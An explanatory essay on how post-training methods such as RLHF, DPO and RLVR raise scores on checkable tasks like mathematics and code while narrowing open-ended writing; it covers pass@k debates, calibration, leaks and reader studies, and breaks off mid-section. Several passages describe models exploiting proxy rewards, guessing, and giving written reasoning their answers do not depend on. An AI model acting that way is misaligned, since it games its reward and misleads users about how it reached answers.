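# The uneven effects of post-training on checkable and open-ended tasks

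## Post-training, checkable tasks and open-ended tasks

After a language model has learned to predict text, post-training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. The model is first trained to imitate good answers, then rewarded for some of its own answers over others. Post-training has sharply raised scores on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer. On tasks without a right answer, such as fiction or advice, quality has risen less clearly, and the answers have become more alike.

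At a developer town hall in January 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found the writing of GPT-5.2, then the company's latest model, "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

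Altman blamed priorities. In his view, teaching a model to code doesn't damage its prose, and the prose should recover once somebody attends to it. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, raised the possibility that improving a model in one domain now makes it worse in others. If the training itself causes this trade-off, more attention to writing will make code worse unless the method changes. Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator takes this second view in the firm's *Requests for Startups*, where he calls the decline in writing "a structural issue" and blames the same reward signals that make models good at code. He gives no evidence for this, and he is inviting founders to build a competing product.

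The history after GPT-5.2 fits Altman's account somewhat better. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a review of a later release, relays many reports of much improved writing, and OpenAI's notes for an update of GPT-5.5 Instant describe the model as "easier to read" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*). But then the complaint came back. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman wrote that the models were very smart and that making them "nice to work with" would be a priority for upcoming releases (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This history could result from a company repeatedly putting writing second, or from a trade-off that has to be overcome again with each release. It is weak evidence for either view because it consists entirely of users' impressions and a company's remarks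 about its own products.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has post-trained several open models, partly accepts both explanations. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that style is hard to measure, so training favors goals that are easier to score. He also argues that no company will give up mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose, because better prose earns less. Judging between these explanations requires knowing something about what each stage of training does.

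### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt with two sentences giving the president's name and his dates in office.

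Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers written by people or other language models. This teaches the format of a conversation and some basic skills. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe is the basis for most later ones, was trained on about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them from other models. SFT trains the model to imitate every example, and the data don't show which of two decent answers is better.

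Preference tuning adds that information. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller, human or machine, picks the better one. The method suits goals that are hard to put into words. For example, most people could choose the better of two letters of condolence, even though few could define a good one.

Labellers cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to put out a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the gap between their rewards:

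P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The −log value is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points and 2.13 for a pair it ranks wrongly by two points, so most of the learning comes from confident mistakes.

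The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The formula also treats a divided group of labellers as if they shared a mild preference. Suppose 60 labellers in 100 firmly want a story to open plainly and the other 40 firmly want a lush opening. The best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or about 0.4 points in favour of the plain opening. The gap would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards the plain opening, so the training signal doesn't show that 40 of them firmly disagreed. Interconnects lists this averaging over users among the reasons why AI prose lacks a voice.

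Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a strong optimiser will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the model for straying from where it started. The whole objective is:

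maximise, over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, x a prompt from the training set, y an answer that π generates, and π_ref a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over π's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β is the weight on the KL penalty. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase its reward.

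A toy example shows how strongly β affects variety. Suppose the reference model opens a story in one of two ways, plain or lush, half the time each, and the reward model scores the plain opening one point higher. A model that always writes the plain opening gains half a point of average reward and incurs a penalty of β · log 2, about 0.69β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, so dropping the lush opening beats keeping the even split by a wide margin. At β = 1 the penalty of 0.69 exceeds the gain, and the best policy, which has an exact formula, is a mixture that still favours the plain opening. Variety falls even though the reward model only scores the lush opening lower than the plain one and does not treat it as a fault.

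Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program instead of from opinion. The program checks each answer against a key or runs the model's code against tests, and the result is used to update the model. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in their work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. Their RLVR run used only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, soon applied the method at a larger scale, training its R1 model on reasoning problems until scores stopped rising. Lambert estimates that post-training still made up only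 about 5% of R1's total computing, with 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. The amounts have grown quickly since, and by 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling these methods could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

In practice, developers mix these stages and repeat them. After a large training run on reasoning problems, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and one quarter general requests. It finished with a round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models. For several 2026 models, developers trained a separate specialist for each domain, then merged their skills into one model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, had nine specialists. In all of these recipes, developers decide what share of the training goes to writing, and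 to that extent Altman's talk of priorities describes an ordinary engineering choice.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems need not harm a model's other abilities. Tülu 3's final stage used only mathematics prompts, and according to Lambert the model kept its abilities across a broad set of tests. But the run was brief, and stable test scores do not guarantee that the model's prose was unaffected.

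### Checkability as a matter of degree

Verifiable rewards need something to verify, and tasks differ a great deal in how much they offer. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made the best-known attempt to turn this into a principle. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

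- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Arithmetic sits near the top of the scale because someone can prepare an answer key once and a program can then consult it millions of times during training. The key matters because, as Wei points out, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as much work as adding them. Developers can move some other tasks up the scale in the same way, by doing work in advance.

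Code with tests ranks slightly lower in checkability. Reading someone else's program to see whether it works is slow, but a good test suite can check it in seconds. How well the results reflect quality depends on the suite. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought of, or be too tangled for colleagues to maintain.

Summarization is only partly checkable. A checker can go through a summary and see whether the original supports each claim. This is laborious (Wei notes that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it), but people would mostly agree on the results. However, careful readers with different purposes can disagree about whether the summary picked out the points that matter.

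Even less of legal advice can be checked. A program can confirm that a cited statute exists and that a filing deadline is correct. But it may take years to learn whether settling a case was wise, if it ever becomes clear, because nobody sees how the trial would have gone. Competent lawyers also disagree beforehand about whether to settle. Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people.

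A program can check almost nothing about a short story beyond its length, its language and whether it kept to the prompt. Writing one is a fully open-ended task because any prompt allows many acceptable stories and there is no agreed procedure for ranking them.

A reward model can score thousands of short stories in parallel, each in an instant and on a continuous scale. This gives fiction the fast, scalable and continuous reward it otherwise lacks, so training runs as smoothly on fiction as on algebra. But the scores are not objective truth, and how closely they track real quality is an open question for every new reward model. Training on fiction can therefore appear to be working, with reward rising steadily, while the stories get no better.

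Wei's law uses "proportional" loosely, since he offers no scale for measuring either quantity. His main support is that most proposed AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. He also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This slightly weakens his argument, because if hard-to-verify tasks seldom become benchmarks, solved benchmarks are little evidence about progress on those tasks. Models may be failing to improve at fiction, or they may be improving without anyone having a good way to show it. The law is best read as a sound explanation of why models improved at checkable tasks first.

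### Plateau and narrowing

People who complain that post-training "flattens" a model's writing may be describing a plateau, in which quality stops rising or rises far less than it does on checkable tasks. They may also mean narrowing, in which the model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. Friedman's criticism that reward signals "flatten voice and style" could refer to either or both, and the two problems have different remedies.

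GPT-6.2 Astra is a plausible example of a plateau. OpenAI reported new highs for it on professional and scientific benchmarks, but early testers found its summaries needlessly hard to understand (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An OpenAI employee replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last few days before launch and that some reviewers had missed the changes, though he granted that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. The testers commented on the quality of the summaries and did not address how much several summaries of the same document would vary. If its users were right, GPT-5.2's prose had declined rather than plateaued.

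Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, demonstrated narrowing in a small experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured records of events into English sentences. Every event had two correct wordings, and in most cases one was shorter, for instance because it omitted an optional "that". The reward favoured correct answers and penalised length. Without a KL penalty, even the mildest length penalty they tried led the model to use the shorter wording over 98% of the time in the constructions with "that", whereas human writers choose between the two forms by context. The model still succeeded at its task, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that it had almost stopped using the longer wording. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 made the shift more gradual.

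Clark and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for one small model on an artificial task. Still, the result gives Friedman's structural view a mechanism, since rewarding correct and short answers changed the model's grammar without anyone asking for it. The paper also contains evidence that the damage isn't inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on features that make sentences hard for people to process, such as stacked nouns and long gaps between related words.

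A model can improve on one kind of flattening while it gets worse on the other. Base models are varied but unreliable. According to Interconnects, post-training has not forced them into its narrower style, and they can produce great writing, but not dependably. A post-trained model may be more reliable but less varied. Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-generated news summary and so a weak source, describes a test in which 15 models designed app screens. All of them met more than 90% of the criteria in each brief, and the best beat the human reference, yet their designs resembled one another more than they resembled human work. The test compared different models and did not measure them before and after training, so it does not show that training narrowed their output, but it does show that high marks and low variety can occur together.

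Someone who asks for one wedding speech sees one answer and cares only about its quality. Narrowing, in which a model's answers to the same request become more alike, is visible only to someone who reads many of those answers, such as a teacher with thirty essays or a novelist who asks for ten plots and gets the same one each time. A win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, doesn't measure narrowing because each comparison covers only one pair of answers. It can rise from 50% to 70% even as the novelist's ten plots become identical.

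## Measuring gains on tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and code answers are easy to score because the program that computes the reward in training can also grade the test. But the average score can rise even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems, if it answers enough others correctly on the first try. Part of the rise may also come from leaked questions or tidier formatting rather than better mathematics or coding.

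### How a checker trains a model

Much of the research on verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write this comparison, the answer's "advantage", as:

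advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of 8 answers of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Other groups of 8 give different values:

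| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the model rarely solves the problem. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The hardest problems, which the model never solves, therefore contribute nothing however often they come up. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on an unusually long training run, describes removing problems that the model always or never solves as training proceeds.

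The signal is strong because a checker can mark millions of answers with little compute, and its marks don't depend on how long, polite or confident an answer is. A reward model's score may depend on all of these. But in mathematics the checker checks only the final answer, so every token in a correct response gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to a sound step or to an error that another error cancelled out.

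### First-try accuracy, coverage and majority voting

A model's pass@1 is its average accuracy with one attempt per problem. Its pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers often call pass@k at a large k the model's coverage. Majority voting also takes k attempts but submits only the most common answer.

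Pass@1 measures how well a model serves an ordinary user, who asks once. Pass@k matters to someone who can recognise a right answer among many, such as a programmer with a test suite. Majority voting works without a checker, provided the final answers are short enough to compare.

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given try. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. Model B always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 70% on both measures. If A is a model before post-training and B is the same model afterwards, a developer who reports only pass@1 will announce a gain of 20 points and omit that the model can no longer solve 30% of the problems, all of which A could solve within a few tries. Majority voting reveals this loss if A's wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer then wins the vote on nearly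 every problem and A easily beats B. If A makes the same mistake each time it fails, the right answer wins the vote on only about half the problems, and B scores higher.

Estimating pass@k takes some care, because a single batch of k attempts gives a noisy result. The usual method draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and works out how often a random choice of k from the n would miss them all:

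pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether post-trained models behave like model B. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their starting models, mainly from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family (7 to 32 billion parameters). They gave both the same prompts and sampled each problem many times, up to 1,024 in some tests. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks and on code and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the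 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell steadily.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more often and adds no new ones. In their tests, raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, recovered only part of the lost coverage. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, since such a penalty should protect variety. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation) did raise coverage above the base model's.

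NVIDIA's ProRL project replied that such runs were too short and too narrow. It trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for longer, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned this model on R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's separate report on prolonged training, gives average pass@1 gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they can't settle the dispute about coverage because pass@1 measures success on a single attempt.

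In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at NVIDIA, compared NVIDIA's second ProRL model with the model it was trained from. They gave each model 3,404 questions and at least 1,024 attempts per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some rarely solved questions would fall into either group by chance, but chance should add about equally to both. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to ProRL's argument for broader training. On a hard graph-colouring task, first-try accuracy was 12% for the starting model and 96% for the first ProRL model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first ProRL model scored 28% on the first try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024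 attempts the ProRL model reached only 30% and the starting model 40%.

Wen and colleagues made a different objection, that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, especially at large k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test in this field, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per answer. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

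That weakens the case built on AIME, but it doesn't refute the code results, because guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test. Yue and colleagues had also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. These are small samples of easy mathematics, but people judged the reasoning, whereas Wen and colleagues used a model. That model had itself been trained to reason and might favour reasoning written in the style it learned, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

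Researchers published more before-and-after measurements in 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from two Qwen3 models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over its training problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports smaller experiments, as does *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), which studies a 1-billion-parameter model.

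| Study | Model and test | pass@1, before → after | pass@k, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (k = 256) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, same problems | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
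| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B, 30 problems | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |

Several of these falls in coverage are tiny. The one in *What Broke & Why* is a single problem out of 30, and the one on AIME 2025 is two problems. More importantly, first-try accuracy rose in every row, while coverage rose only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that the small model could nearly always solve within 256 tries. When Wu and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a range of mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved 83 questions that it hadn't solved before training but failed on 104 that it had.

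Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer to each problem, gives a result in between. With 16 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' smaller model got 20 of the 120 AIME problems right by this method before training and 31 afterwards. Someone who cannot check the answers is clearly better off with the trained model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lost coverage to training on problems the model can already solve. A problem that the model solves once in 8 tries already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so further training on it can't add to coverage, though it still concentrates probability on favoured solutions. Most updates in a normal run go to such problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through their data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, some problems that the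 starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in the current group, coverage rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, but their version gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so the model still learns to avoid its wrong answers.

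In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that such a trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model has two strategies, algebra and geometry. Algebra solves 70% of the problems, geometry solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that picks each strategy half the time is model A from the example above. Training favours algebra because it succeeds more often, and a model that always uses algebra is model B. Liu shows that whenever each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. The trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem doesn't establish which case describes real models, where strategies surely overlap to some extent.

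The best argument that training can take a model beyond its base abilities concerns problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve lets it produce complex solutions it could not produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 tries, but at 95% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the full solution is new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also holds that training can go beyond the base model, and says standard methods fall short because they get no signal from problems the model always fails.

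The dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 8,000 tries, one side says it has the ability and the other says it doesn't. The two sides agree more about the measurements than their papers' titles suggest. Training with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The trained model also solves some new problems, but in most of the runs that researchers have checked, it loses more problems than it gains. Those runs used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger runs behind commercial models, whose developers seldom release the base model needed for a comparison.

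Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the gain doesn't require the loss. They had the 4-billion-parameter base model write each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It has to run both models at every step, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a product.

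### The alignment tax and calibration

Post-training has not always raised scores on checkable tasks. When OpenAI applied preference tuning to GPT-3 in 2022 to make InstructGPT, labellers much preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Training improves what the reward measures, and InstructGPT's reward didn't measure reading comprehension. OpenAI called the drop in scores an "alignment tax" and reversed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than a larger KL penalty. Preference tuning had improved open-ended answers while damaging some checkable ones, which is the reverse of today's complaint about post-training.

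A year later, the performance loss from post-training had nearly vanished from exam results. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before post-training and 74.0% after, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. But post-training worsened its calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it gives its answer an 80% probability.

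To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The first gap is 15 points and the second is zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the error of GPT-4's base model was 0.007. After post-training it was 0.074, about ten times as large, although the model's exam scores barely changed.

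Training with verifiable rewards could plausibly have a similar effect. A checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a worked solution, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as a mistake, so the training encourages guessing. In related work on newer models, Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all 32 agree and rises as they spread out. ProRL training raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and cut this entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3% and entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models became much more consistent, but this doesn't show that they became overconfident, since entropy also falls when a model settles on correct answers. To test for overconfidence, an evaluator would have to compare the size of the majority on each question with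 how often the majority is right.

### Gains that are not real

If test questions and answers leaked into a model's training text, the model may be recalling a correct answer instead of working it out. Leaks can distort a comparison in either direction, because a base model that has memorised some answers will also produce them within a few hundred tries, which inflates its pass@k. Zhang and colleagues deleted every problem that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 from their reinforcement learning data, which protects against leaks at that stage but not in pretraining. Wen and colleagues put most weight on AIME 2025 because its problems appeared after their base model's training data ended. A developer can apply the same check to any run by separately scoring questions published before and after the training data ended. If most of the gain is on the older questions, memorisation is a likely cause.

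Another part of a gain may be formatting. Automatic markers usually look for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and base models often put it somewhere else or never give one. Suppose a base model solves 50 problems in 100 but presents only 40 of the answers properly, and the trained model solves 52 and presents them all. The score rises by 12 points, but only 2 of those come from solving more problems. Chen and colleagues tried a more lenient rule, which accepts a correct answer in any box in the response, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gain from short training runs to better presentation. Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start each response with "Alright", as the trained model does, and this recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. Some of that may be better reasoning, since the opening affects everything that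 follows, but it is unlikely to be new mathematical knowledge. For a fair comparison, researchers can mark both models leniently or first teach the base model the format with a few examples.

A correct answer can also come with reasoning that is unsound, or that the model didn't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its written reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability barely changed, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 17 a second model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On the tasks where both measures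 ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Where a model can answer without using its reasoning, that condition fails, and training no longer pushes the model to reason well. Even in their own training run, once the model was answering most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The gain in accuracy is real in such cases, but it would mislead someone who took the score as evidence that the explanations are right, such as a student using the model to learn mathematics. Yu and colleagues found two remedies that preserved accuracy: a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning beforehand,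 or an extra reward for reasoning that the answer depends on.

### Frontier scores in late 2026

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, show how far performance on checkable tasks has risen. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with research-level problems, the best model scored about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The 97.6% is a single model's score, while the claim that AI has solved every problem at least once is based on pooled results from many models and attempts, much like pass@k.

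A saturated test can no longer show whether a new training run helped, so evaluators need harder ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture without human help, for at most $300 a problem, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Scores were low because of these conditions as well as the difficulty of the problems. AI had already settled famous questions that year, including the unit distance conjecture, but the number of attempts and amount of computing were not disclosed. The design also removes two of the false gains above, since Lean rejects unsound proofs and a lucky final answer gets no credit. Leaks are still possible, because the existing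 literature may contain a solution that nobody has noticed.

Progress is uneven even among checkable tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores measure how capable the finished products are, but not how much of that capability came from post-training, because the products also differ in pretraining, size and much else.

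## Judging quality where there is no right answer

A program can check an algebra answer, but a person has to read a model's short stories to judge whether a training run improved them. The evaluator must choose the readers, what to ask them and how many answers to collect, and changing the readers alone can reverse the result.

### Whom to ask

The readers can be crowd workers, the product's own users, experts or another language model (an LLM judge). Crowd workers are cheap and easy to find. Users judge answers to their own questions, though most spend little time on each answer. Experts notice more but are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can compare thousands of answers overnight for a small fee.

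Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked experts and general readers to judge the same texts. They had 28 writers, nearly all from master of fine arts programmes in creative writing, imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which consisted of 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better written one. The 28 writers served as the expert readers but never judged their own work, and another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, served as the general readers.

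The experts chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI passage. A win rate of 57% therefore gives (57/43)², or about 1.8. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases. This higher figure seems to count each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert readers.

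The two groups also differed in how far their members agreed with one another. Researchers usually measure this with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

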